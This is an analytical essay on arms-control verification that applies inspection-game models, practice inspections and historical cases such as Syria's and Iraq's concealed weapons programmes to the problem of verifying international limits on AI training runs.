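A host that can count visits knows when the inspector has none left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution to Dresher's version of this problem. In the smallest case, the inspector has one visit to use in one of two periods. The visit always catches cheating under way at the time but cannot detect cheating in the other period.

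With the same illustrative stakes of 1 and 4, the inspector should use the visit in the first period with a probability of one in six. A host that cheats in the first period then gains 1 five times in six and loses 4 once in six, for an average gain of one sixth. A host that waits gains 1 only if the inspector has already used the visit, so its average gain is also one sixth. Both plans are better for the host than complying throughout, so a single visit can't fully deter it.

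Maschler found that the inspector does better by openly committing to such a schedule. The host then cheats only after the inspector has used its last visit. Under a treaty with an annual quota, the danger would come at the end of the year if the inspecting side had used up its visits early.

All this assumes that a violation leaves no evidence for inspectors to find later. That assumption fits a chemical plant poorly, but it may be closer to the truth for a training run.

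Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in advanced AI development agreed between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a secret restart takes effect. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the rival would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than six months after two years. Once that time falls below 6.9 months, in month 19, the monitoring needed to deter a restart costs more than the agreement is worth to the two countries. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start.

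These dates depend on the payoffs Gan assumes. He counts only the resources monitoring uses, not the secrets it might expose, so the real limit could come sooner.

### Sites missing from the list

Suppose a host has declared 100 sites and is cheating at one of them. Inspectors who visit 20 at random have a 20% chance of reaching it. If the host is instead cheating at an undeclared site, they have no chance of reaching it, even if they visit all 100 declared sites.

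Dresher warned in 1962 that a cheat might tamper with the population from which inspectors draw their sample. Baker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI. A rational violator picks the route where it is least likely to be caught, so a set of checks detects cheating only about as well as its weakest part. Visiting more declared data centers would therefore do little to deter a government that could build a hidden one. The argument is weaker if hiding a site is expensive, or if building one creates signs that others can see from outside.

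To catch cheating at an undeclared site, somebody has to find the site, a government has to demand a visit, and the inspectors have to find evidence. The chance of detection is the product of the chances of these three steps. If they are 50%, 80% and 50%, again for illustration, the chance of detection is 20%, just enough to deter the host at stakes of 1 and 4. If governments are willing to demand a visit only a quarter of the time, it falls to about 6%. A right to demand inspections therefore deters hosts only to the extent that they expect someone to use it.

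### What a refusal reveals

How incriminating a refusal is depends on how often honest hosts refuse. Suppose 100 of 1,000 hosts are cheating. If 90% of the cheaters and 20% of the honest hosts refuse an inspection, there are 90 refusals from cheaters and 180 from honest hosts. Only 90 of the 270 hosts that refuse are cheating, so a refusal raises the probability that a host is cheating from 10% to 33%.

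This applies Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. The result is sensitive to how often honest hosts refuse. If only 1% of them did, a refusal would raise the probability that the host is cheating to 91%. Managed access that removes innocent reasons to refuse, or a treaty that makes any refusal a breach, can make refusals more informative.

Innocent hosts can have strategic reasons to refuse inspections. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that turns inspectors away so that a stronger rival can't be sure it is unarmed. This uncertainty partly substitutes for a weapon, which reduces the small power's incentive to build one. But the rival, lacking information, can make costly mistakes. In their model, tough messages that trigger inspections always increase the risk that the small power will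 arm.

The 10% starting figure also depends on the inspections. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, compares two hypothetical detection systems. The better one flags 76% of violations instead of 30% and wrongly flags 10% of innocent hosts instead of 20%. The host responds by cheating 12% of the time instead of 53%. As a result, a warning from the better system leaves the observer only 50% sure of a violation, compared with 63% under the worse one, because the observer has more reason to doubt that the host would cheat.

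O'Neill was responding to Reagan administration officials who wanted verification to produce unambiguous evidence. His example shows that ambiguous warnings can be a by-product of effective deterrence, but not that they usually are.

### What a clean visit proves

Suppose that all 270 hosts that refused let the inspectors in a few days later. If the inspectors had gone in immediately, they would have found evidence at 90% of the cheaters' sites. Nine cheaters would have passed, along with the 180 honest hosts, so a clean result would have cut the probability that a host was cheating from 33% to about 5%.

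But the cheaters have had time to remove evidence. If inspectors now find evidence at only 20% of the cheaters' sites, 72 cheaters pass. A clean result then leaves suspicion at 29%, barely lower than before the visit, so even a perfectly conducted inspection may give the other side almost no reassurance.

This arithmetic assumes that inspectors never find false evidence and that cheaters are as willing as honest hosts to relent. The result depends mostly on how much evidence survives the delay. Delay also weakens deterrence. With stakes of 1 and 4, if delay cuts the chance of finding a violation to 20%, inspectors would have to come every time to deter cheating.

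### Whether to make an accusation

A government that demands a challenge inspection risks making a serious public accusation and failing to support it. Suppose the government believes there is a 70% chance that the host is cheating, and a 30% chance that an inspection would prove it if so. The chance of getting proof is then 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, which leaves a 79% chance of an unsupported accusation. Demanding the inspection is worthwhile only if the benefit of proof is more than 79/21 times the harm of an empty result, or almost four times as large.

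In this example, making inspections more likely to prove cheating encourages their use more than giving accusers better intelligence does. Even if the government were certain of the violation, the visit would still fail to prove it 70% of the time, so the benefit of proof would have to be 2.3 times the harm from an empty result. If the government remained 70% sure but a visit could prove 90% of actual violations, the benefit would need to be only 0.6 times the harm.

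An inspection that found nothing would also persuade the accusing government less than it persuaded the public. By Bayes' rule, the government would still think it 62% likely that the host was cheating, but would find it harder to convince anyone else.

The calculation treats every outcome short of proof as equally bad and leaves out side benefits, such as the chance that a demand might frighten the host into closing a programme or strengthen deterrence elsewhere. Other members would share those benefits, while the accuser would bear most of the harm from being wrong, so members would probably make fewer requests than would be best for the group.

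Even a government with good evidence of a violation may prefer to keep quiet. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that exposing a violation can weaken other states' reasons to comply or damage the accuser's ability to detect future cheating. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, build this into a model in which a state such as the United States can obscure a violation but an international body such as the IAEA cannot.

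An observer's caution about making accusations also affects the host. O'Neill constructs a second example in which better detection slightly increases cheating, from 12.5% to 14.3%. The new detection system is most useful to an observer who waits for strong evidence, so the observer accuses less readily and the host cheats more.

### Why an unused right is hard to interpret

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, which is consistent with two opposite explanations. One is that governments would readily request an inspection if they suspected cheating, and nobody cheats because potential cheats know this. The other is that governments consider accusations so damaging to make that they would not request an inspection whatever they suspected, and potential cheats know this too. There would also be no requests if no member had wanted chemical weapons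 in the first place.

The absence of requests is, by itself, weak evidence about whether challenge inspections deter violations or are a dead letter. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely at first, and the chance of seeing no requests is 90% under deterrence and 95% under a dead letter. By Bayes' rule, seeing no requests raises the probability of a dead letter only from 50% to about 51%.

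Mistaken suspicions help distinguish the accounts, because governments can wrongly suspect one another even when deterrence stops violations. If ten serious but mistaken suspicions had arisen, and members were ready to demand an inspection in half of such cases, the chance of seeing no requests would be one in 1,024. The absence of requests over nearly three decades therefore counts against the idea that members are ready to use the right, unless they settled their suspicions in some other way, as some did through the convention's clarification procedures.

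More direct evidence would have to come from government records and later discoveries. Documents would support the deterrence explanation if they showed that officials had abandoned or decided against a forbidden programme because they feared a challenge inspection. The case that challenge inspection is a dead letter would be stronger if a violation was discovered that other members had suspected at the time without requesting an inspection. Records of governments drafting requests and then shelving them would show why they didn't go ahead.

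### When openness is dangerous

In the models so far, inspectors already have a right of access. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely grant enough access. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and another can respond by attacking or by building up its own forces. The first state can accept monitoring, which makes secret arming easier to detect but may also reveal where its forces are weak.

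Monitoring must be good enough to deter the host from cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the other side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Suppose that deterring the host requires a 60% chance of detection, but access that gives more than a 50% chance would reveal enough to make an attack attractive. Then no level of access satisfies both sides, even though both would be better off with an agreement. If managed access raised the safe limit to 70%, any access that gave a 60% to 70% chance of detection would work.

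Their most surprising result is that the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating might be, if the host could open up without revealing other secrets of military use. With good enough monitoring, the second state would learn of any cheating as soon as it would have learned of open arming without an agreement, and both would save the cost of an arms race in the meantime.

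Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring can miss violations but doesn't produce false alarms, and that its budget is negligible. Adding false alarms would make agreements harder to sustain, for the reasons Avenhaus and O'Neill give. Coe and Vaynman also assume that both sides would be better off with an agreement if they could enforce it, which may not be true for a country confident of winning a race.

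They test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. In the interwar talks, France wanted inspections to keep Germany militarily inferior, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The powers limited large warships, which spies could count without inspections, but not armies or air forces. The authors argue that Iraq's government obstructed inspectors after it had stopped its weapons programmes because it feared that the United States would use the access to overthrow it. The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused.

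How severe the trade-off is depends on what else inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on producing the material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Producing the material takes a few large plants that work slowly, but a state could assemble bombs quickly at any of many military bases. Inspectors checking the second ban would therefore see far more.

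### Why dual-use technology makes it worse

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) attribute much of this variation to how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and an inspection could reveal more unrelated secrets when the technology is more widespread.

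They assessed 24 military technologies and found that the two properties together matched the record of arms control fairly well:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited access |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and recent space weapons: almost no agreements |

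Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner a "dead zone" because limits on technologies there require intrusive inspections that states can't safely accept. A technology's position can change. The superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, partly because military rockets still looked too much like those used to launch satellites. By the 1970s, missiles in underground silos looked very different from civilian launch sites, and agreements followed.

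Vaynman and Volpe's study does not directly support placing AI in the dead zone, although the same chips can be used by a bank, a laboratory or an army. They excluded components such as microprocessors from their cases. They expected most of the excluded technologies to fall in the dead zone and noted that no agreements limited them, but thought the reason might be that states had little to gain from limits. Daley places large clusters of AI chips somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. The clusters are large and visible from outside, as silos are, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are doing, as with a fermenter that can make either vaccines or biological agents.

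### How better monitoring could hinder an agreement

Daley argues that better monitoring could worsen the trade-off in AI, even though inspectors could learn more from less access. The analytical tools that detect a forbidden training run could also reveal a laboratory's schedule of experiments, the reliability of a country's chips or how fast it could mobilise them in a crisis. The host would also have to consider what future systems might extract from data it hands over today.

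He describes a feedback loop in which the host fears such inferences and restricts what it provides, so the other side becomes less sure that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the host more fearful.

Coe and Vaynman's two requirements show when this would happen. On a scale of access from 0 to 100, suppose the monitoring side needs at least 40 and the host can safely allow up to 50. Better analysis might reduce what the monitoring side needs to 30. If it also reduced the host's safe limit to 25, agreement would no longer be possible. If the safe limit fell only to 45, the room for agreement would grow. Daley's conclusion therefore holds only when better tools lower the host's safe limit by more than they lower the access the monitoring side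 needs. He offers no measurements of either effect.

Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", which means designing monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else, and so that the host can check what the monitors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley regards it as conjecture that anyone could do this for large AI clusters against a hostile state. He also assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. If a lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept monitoring, however well the filter worked.

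## What practice inspections showed

The deterrence formula depends on *d*, the chance that a visit to a cheating host finds the violation. Practice inspections are the obvious way to measure *d*, but most tested something else, usually whether a host could admit inspectors without revealing its secrets. An American trial in 1967 is a rare exception because its organisers counted how often the inspectors were right.

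### Opening sensitive buildings

Britain began rehearsing challenge inspections in the late 1980s, while diplomats were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. A Foreign Office minister told Parliament in June 1989 that, as far as he knew, no other country had done so (Hansard, 1989). The programme covered six government-owned sites over two years. A defence minister, who did not name the sites, said the programme aimed to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting national security, and to draw lessons for the talks in Geneva (Hansard, 1990).

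The main finding was that a host can offer some form of access to any building. But a Foreign Office official told Tucker's 2002 workshop that the access should have limits, so the host has to prepare the site carefully. Hosts who didn't know an answer did better to look it up than to guess. When a host seemed too helpful, the inspectors suspected that it was steering them. In one trial, the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of intelligence to gather. The hosts confined him to a small room, and he called a press conference to accuse them of hiding essential information.

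These findings are mostly about how a site should host an inspection. The aims given to Parliament did not include catching a concealed violation, and "some access" may be far less than inspectors would need to catch one. The trials did influence the negotiations. Britain submitted a 25-page analysis of the results in July 1990, and the final treaty adopted managed access. Britain later held two joint trials with Germany and others at civil chemical plants.

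Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States also held trials. According to Tucker, all of the national trials used teams of roughly ten people. Some exposed practical weaknesses:

- In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about 75% of what they heard.
- At a commercial chemical plant, the inspection coincided with a change of shift. Dozens of vehicles left at once, so the inspectors concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.
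- At American military sites, hosts tended to make the opening briefing as uninformative as possible.

### A large site, on paper

A team of ten could not cover a major chemical complex. Tucker brought together 28 experts from eight countries in Washington in May 2002 to find out what a bigger inspection would involve. They talked through a fictional case stage by stage, without inspecting a site.

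In the scenario, the United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at an undeclared 700-acre complex with about 50 structures and 600 workers. The US evidence is a doctor's second-hand report, an intercepted telephone call and infrared images of unusual night-time activity. The OPCW decides to send 30 inspectors.

Transport causes the first problem. The OPCW has no aircraft and has found chartering too expensive, so the team takes commercial flights, each with only ten free seats. Four inspectors go ahead, and the other 26 follow on three flights the next day. The host keeps the advance party at the airport until everyone has arrived, as it is entitled to do. The team reaches the site 33 hours after the first landing, within the treaty's limit, and gets inside almost six days after the American request.

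The 84-hour limit runs day and night, so the experts assumed that each of the thirty inspectors would spend eight hours a day inspecting, eight on reports and support, and eight resting. That leaves about ten people inspecting at any moment, some of them guarding the gates. The OPCW couldn't hire outside specialists for the team, had few technically skilled interpreters, and did not recruit experts in forensic computing, whom an AI inspectorate could hardly do without.

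Laboratory analysis would also be limited. The OPCW estimated that a team could collect and analyse five to seven samples on site. The host could insist on software that hides part of each result. At the strictest setting, the chemist learns only whether a banned chemical is present, not which one.

The fictional host breaks few rules but wastes the inspectors' time. It sends all the workers home, supposedly to make access easier, which leaves only the manager to interview and nobody who can find certain keys. At a research laboratory, it lets the team enter five of 15 rooms, chosen at random. If the evidence were in one room, the team would miss it two times in three. Several experts thought the inspectors should have walked past every room with the doors open before choosing five. They considered random selection better suited to rows of identical buildings, such as storage bunkers. Random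 selection would call for the same caution at a data center whose halls look alike but are used for different work.

Money and publicity cause further trouble. The OPCW's budget set nothing aside for challenge inspections, so paying for one would mean cutting routine inspections. The experts suggested a contingency fund. They also wanted a press adviser on the team, because the country's name leaks, television crews gather at the gate, and the host declares its innocence in daily briefings while the inspectors can say very little.

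The inspection finds no banned chemicals but leaves some ambiguities unexplained. The host then demands compensation for its costs, lost profits and bad publicity. Because the organisers wrote this ending, it is not evidence that real inspections would fail. The workshop is more useful for identifying delays and shortages that a treaty's timetable doesn't show.

### Searching for a staged explosion

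The organisation preparing to enforce the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has rehearsed an inspection at full scale. In November and December 2014, 40 inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometres of Jordan, the largest area the treaty allows, for signs of an underground nuclear test. Mackby, a technical observer, describes the exercise in *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (2015). The organisers set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some of the inspectors' samples before the laboratory analysed them. Only a small control team knew the scenario.

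The inspectors started with satellite images, helicopter flights and seismic sensors, and marked 29 areas of interest. Within ten days they were concentrating on two. One had a locked door in a hillside at the end of a short dirt road, and the other was an old quarry with a pipe and wires coming out of the ground.

The team playing the host resisted. It blamed an earthquake for the seismic signal and a medical isotope plant for the radioactive gas. It held up drilling equipment for several days and closed off part of the quarry, which the treaty allows for areas of up to four square kilometres. When a pipe cap came off in an inspector's hand, the host threatened to bar the team from the site.

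The inspectors still managed to sample gas from the soil at the quarry. They found two forms of xenon and one of argon at levels that an expert told Mackby "could be considered as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion". But some inspectors overlooked obvious clues, the team took too few samples, and a high-resolution camera and some radiation detectors malfunctioned.

The head of the evaluation team judged the exercise successful "on its own terms" and better than the 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan, according to the CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully*. The inspectors used 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques, up from ten in 2008. The organisation planned to turn the lessons into a new action plan by the end of 2015.

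The exercise in Jordan showed that a large team can combine many techniques, narrow a huge area down to a quarry and work around a difficult host. But one success is not enough to estimate a detection rate, and the conditions favoured the inspectors. The designers considered 150 locations and picked one that would suit the techniques they wanted to test. They also made sure there was evidence to find, whereas a well-contained explosion might leak no gas. *The gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), a paper for the organisation's own science conference, describes some artificiality as unavoidable.

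Staying ready for inspections on this scale is expensive. The Jordan exercise cost about $20 million, half of it in voluntary contributions of money and equipment. The next exercise ran in Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026, with about 250 experts and 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The teams had about 900 square kilometres in which to search for planted sites, according to Hartman's *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (2026).

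### When the host puts security first

Britain and Norway came closer to running a controlled comparison. Since 2007 they have studied how a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that a nuclear-armed country had dismantled a warhead. In their 2008 and 2009 exercises, British inspectors visited a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, where a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the core of a bomb. The organisers told both teams to cooperate.

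The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom - Norway Initiative* (2012) describes a practice inspection in December 2010, for which the two countries swapped roles. Norwegian inspectors, some with experience of chemical or nuclear inspections, visited a low-security building on a site of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The organisers changed the host's instructions, telling it to put security first, volunteer little and behave as if it had never dealt with inspectors.

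The host refused to provide building plans, allow satellite positioning or explain how the weapon's container was built. It admitted four inspectors at a time for 75 minutes, citing explosive and radiation safety, although it also wanted small groups because they were easier to control. The inspectors thought the 75 minutes covered their time in the room with the container, but the host counted all their time in the building, so changing into protective clothing used up much of the visit. Host staff operated all the equipment and checked the inspectors' notes before releasing copies.

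The inspectors saw the container and checked its seals, but they couldn't work out how someone might divert nuclear material from the building. They left with much less confidence than the teams of 2008 and 2009. The report recommends clearer definitions and suggests that inspectors would need several familiarisation visits.

The comparison is loose because the building and the inspectors changed along with the host's attitude. It also measured confidence rather than accuracy, because the scenario included no diversion for the inspectors to find. Still, it shows that an honest host can look suspicious by being careful.

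Inspectors may need to see less if they only have to confirm that something is absent. In March 2023 the UN's disarmament research institute ran a one-day inspection at a Swiss military site, using procedures modelled on the CFE Treaty and New START. Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues describe how radiation measurements confirmed that selected items were not nuclear. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) concluded that it would be practical to verify that states had removed nuclear weapons from their missiles and aircraft. Such a check can avoid much of the difficulty that Britain and Norway had, because an item that isn't a warhead has no warhead design to protect.

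### The trial that counted mistakes

In 1967 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency tested whether inspectors could tell if a country was really destroying nuclear weapons. The US had proposed that both superpowers dismantle some of their weapons and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. Over four months at four American nuclear plants, teams of two and four military officers examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes. The organisers gave the teams four levels of access, from looking at the weapons and the resulting material to studying X-rays.

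Inspectors with the least access were right about whether a weapon was real 49% of the time, according to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969). With the most access, they were right 81% of the time. Doubling the size of the team made little difference. Because 56% of the weapons were real, inspectors with the least access would have done better by calling every weapon real, assuming they judged each one equally often.

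Greater access also exposed more secrets. Moving from the lowest level of access to the highest raised accuracy by 32 percentage points but increased the number of classified items revealed from 34 to 112, which is the trade-off in Coe and Vaynman's model. Even at the highest level, inspectors were wrong about one time in five.

The inspectors did far worse in host-controlled laboratories, where they checked uranium and plutonium recovered from the weapons while technicians secretly swapped materials or altered the equipment. The technicians interfered with 187 of the 504 operations. The inspectors caught seven of these, or about 4%, most of them because equipment failed or a technician made a mistake. A final team of three professional scientists caught none.

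A 4% chance of catching a cheat over a whole inspection would be far below the 20% needed at the earlier stakes of 1 and 4. But a cheat who has to falsify many samples runs the risk each time. If each attempt carried an independent 4% risk, inspectors would have about a 55% chance of catching at least one of 20 attempts. The agency called 4% a substantial risk for the evader, but the risk probably fell during the test because the technicians got better at evasion.

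The agency concluded that inspectors must have complete control of the laboratory. To be reasonably certain that the weapons were real, they would also need complete access to the destruction process. But protecting the secrets would require a specially built facility and much less access. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*, American officials came to see the problem as difficult and "possibly insurmountable". Britain and Norway later worked on a partial solution, a radiation detector with an "information barrier" that keeps sensitive readings from the inspectors.

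The 4% figure comes from uranium and plutonium samples and 1960s equipment, so it cannot serve as an estimate for AI. The reason for the failure is more relevant, because inspectors who check a training run with software and logs that the operator controls would be in much the same position as the officers in the host's laboratory.

### Refusals and requests

The experts at Tucker's workshop doubted that a real violator would behave like the hosts in these exercises. They thought it would almost certainly keep inspectors out of a building that held filled chemical weapons, because refusing would do it less political harm than being caught. The hosts in Jordan and at the British weapons site restricted access, but neither called off the inspection. A detection rate measured in such exercises would therefore apply only to violators that let inspectors in.

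The exercises also skip the decision to ask for an inspection. In the workshop's scenario, the American president orders the request on his advisers' recommendation. The Jordan scenario had the council approve the inspection before the exercise began, and the organisers didn't invent a vote count. Real approval would require council members to accept the political consequences of voting yes, which no exercise has made a government do.

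## Cases in which the truth came out later

The organisers of a practice inspection can judge how well the inspectors did because they know what they hid. In a real inspection, what the host hid usually comes out only if its government falls, it loses a war, or an official who knows its secrets defects. This has happened in Syria, Iraq, the Soviet Union and Libya, which all admitted inspectors while hiding weapons or the means to make them. South Africa is a useful comparison because it chose to disclose its secrets.

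### What Syria declared

In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. The United States and Russia then brokered a plan for Syria to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and give up its arsenal, and the UN Security Council imposed it, as Kimball recounts in *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (2026). Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last shipment left the country in June 2014. By July 2018 inspectors had verified the destruction of all the declared chemicals and production facilities, according to the OPCW's ten-year review, *Accession of the Syrian Arab Republic to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

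All of this work was based on Syria's own declaration. The OPCW had helped Syria prepare it but soon found gaps and contradictions in it. In April 2014 the OPCW's Director-General created the Declaration Assessment Team to establish whether the declaration was accurate and complete.

The team depended on Syrian cooperation. Syrian officials attended every interview, so a weapons scientist who wanted to reveal a hidden store would have had to do it in front of them. The officials also watched inspectors take every sample, and the team gave them copies of its recordings and laboratory results.

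When the team asked for the programme's original records, Syria often replied that they didn't exist or that it couldn't obtain them, so the team had to reconstruct four decades of work from other evidence. It held more than 150 technical meetings and 70 interviews, made more than 40 visits to chemical weapons sites and took more than 160 samples, according to the OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team*. It obtained only a little over 100 documents. An AI agreement could require developers to keep training logs from the day it took effect, so that missing records would themselves be a breach.

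### What the inspectors worked out

The team couldn't compel anyone to answer, but it still got substantial results. By September 2024, Syria had amended its declaration 20 times, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2024). It had admitted to another production facility, four research sites, research on five more chemical agents and several thousand more munitions. The team also found undeclared equipment, which Syria then destroyed under verification.

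In 2016 the OPCW's Director-General, Ahmet Üzümcü, described many of Syria's explanations as "not scientifically or technically plausible", according to Al-Bab (2025), a website about the Arab world. Syria's new answers sometimes contradicted its old ones.

Laboratory results were harder to explain away. In late 2020 inspectors took samples from several large containers and detected a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing, according to Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021). By March 2021 the team had found signs of three undeclared agents, as the Arms Control Association reported in *Syrian Chemicals Stockpile Declaration Still Incomplete*. In July 2024 the team raised two more issues because traces suggested undeclared full-scale production at two declared sites. Inspectors can learn about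 undeclared activity by visiting declared sites, provided the activity took place there and left traces.

In all, the team identified 26 problems with the declaration and resolved seven. In 2023 the OPCW still could not verify what had happened to several hundred tonnes of agents and ingredients, or to several thousand large munitions.

Syria could also halt the work. From April 2021 it refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, and more than two years passed without a full round of consultations. It gave no access to a second OPCW team, which was investigating who had carried out chemical attacks. It also reported that an attack on a former weapons plant had destroyed two chlorine cylinders, which were evidence from a 2018 chemical attack at Douma. Inspectors had last seen the cylinders 60 kilometres from the plant. The OPCW asked Syria in July 2021 to explain the move, and more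 than three years later Syria had not replied.

The strongest evidence that Syria had a hidden stockpile came from sarin attacks. Investigators held the Syrian government responsible for several in 2017, after it had supposedly given up all its sarin. It must have kept some or made more, as the OPCW's members concluded in 2018. Inspectors had detected the deception, but too late to prevent the attacks. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had punished a member in this way, according to Newsday.

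Before the government fell, the OPCW knew that the declaration was false and had a fair idea of what was missing, but it did not know where any remaining weapons were. No member demanded a challenge inspection, perhaps because OPCW teams were already working in the country.

### After Assad

President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities began admitting OPCW teams in March 2025. Syria had declared 26 locations connected with chemical weapons. The OPCW now had information pointing to more than 100 others, according to its *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). In May 2026 its inspectors reported dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of these places, in northern coastal and central Syria.

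Syria's envoy to the OPCW said more than 70 munitions had been found, as reported in Hit 96.7's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons programme recovered*. Syrian authorities counted 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions, 79 in total, according to Demir. Army Times reported that the bombs were the same kind as those dropped on two towns in 2017 and that the rockets matched those fired at Ghouta. Searchers also found mixing equipment and hexamine, according to The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*. Hexamine, a stabiliser, had already linked Assad's forces to sarin attacks, as Abdulghany explains in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*.

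Syria amended its declaration in June 2026, and by September it had reported another production facility, a chemical used to make nerve agents and two storage sites, according to Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026). Inspectors had by then verified the destruction of 42 bombs. The first missile was destroyed in November, according to a report from the Syrian state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (Shatta, 2026). The IAEA found that Assad's government had also failed to report nuclear material (Global Issues, *Security Council LIVE*, 2026).

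The inspectors used largely the same methods as before, visiting sites, taking samples and interviewing scientists, but the Syrian government was now helping them. Syria's UN ambassador told the Security Council that his government had facilitated 32 visits to suspected sites and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Even though bombs had been found, Russia's delegate said in the same meeting that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and that others should check the findings.

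The 79 munitions found are a small share of those missing, less than 4% if "several thousand" means at least 2,000. Assad's forces may have used or destroyed some of the rest, air strikes may have hit others, and some may still be hidden. Abdulghany reports in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that 19 of the 26 problems with the declaration remained open at the end of June 2026, the same number as before the government fell. Syria's own envoy doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, according to Flatoff's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026).

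It is also unclear whether an earlier inspection would have found these weapons. Inspectors know where the munitions were in 2026, but Assad's forces could have moved them several times since 2013. Evidence has gone missing even under a cooperative government. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), reports that when OPCW inspectors went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to assess 75 undeclared cylinders, the cylinders had disappeared. The Syrian army opened an investigation.

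### Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991

Syria's inspectors at least knew that something was wrong. In Iraq, routine nuclear inspections worked as intended and still missed a bomb programme.

IAEA inspectors went about twice a year to Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research centre, where they could check the reactors and fuel stores that Iraq had declared. In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, they correctly found that all the declared fuel was in place. But Iraqi scientists were working on ways to enrich uranium for weapons in other buildings on the site, which the inspectors had no right to enter. Iraq was also building a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya and a second at Ash Sharqat, and had declared neither. Its scientists had irradiated undeclared uranium in one of the inspected reactors and extracted a few grams of plutonium.

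After invading Kuwait, Iraq also started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build a single bomb. American-led bombing in January 1991 ended the programme. Outsiders learned of it only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Inspectors might have found the fuel missing at their next routine visit, but by then Iraq would have had months to work on it. Similarly, if inspectors visited a declared data center only occasionally, an operator could start and finish a forbidden training run between visits.

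The IAEA responded to this failure by seeking wider access, which led to the Additional Protocol.

### Iraq under imposed inspections

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to admit inspectors to any site, declared or not. In June 1991, with help from American intelligence, inspectors went to a military base where Iraq was keeping uranium enrichment equipment, and guards turned them away. A few days later they caught up with the equipment near Falluja and photographed it leaving on trucks while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme in July. In September inspectors found documents from the bomb programme in Baghdad, and when they refused to hand the documents over, Iraqi forces held them in a car park for four days.

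These successes depended on intelligence, a right to go anywhere and a Security Council willing to threaten force. Consent-based inspectors usually cannot count on any of these.

The biological programme took longer to uncover. Inspectors visited its main production plant, Al Hakam, in 1991, but Iraq passed it off as an animal-feed factory. They later traced Iraq's imports of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply, and found that about 17 tonnes were unaccounted for, far more than Iraqi hospitals could plausibly have used. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. After Kamel defected the next month, Iraq admitted putting them in weapons and directed inspectors to more than half a million pages of documents at a chicken farm.

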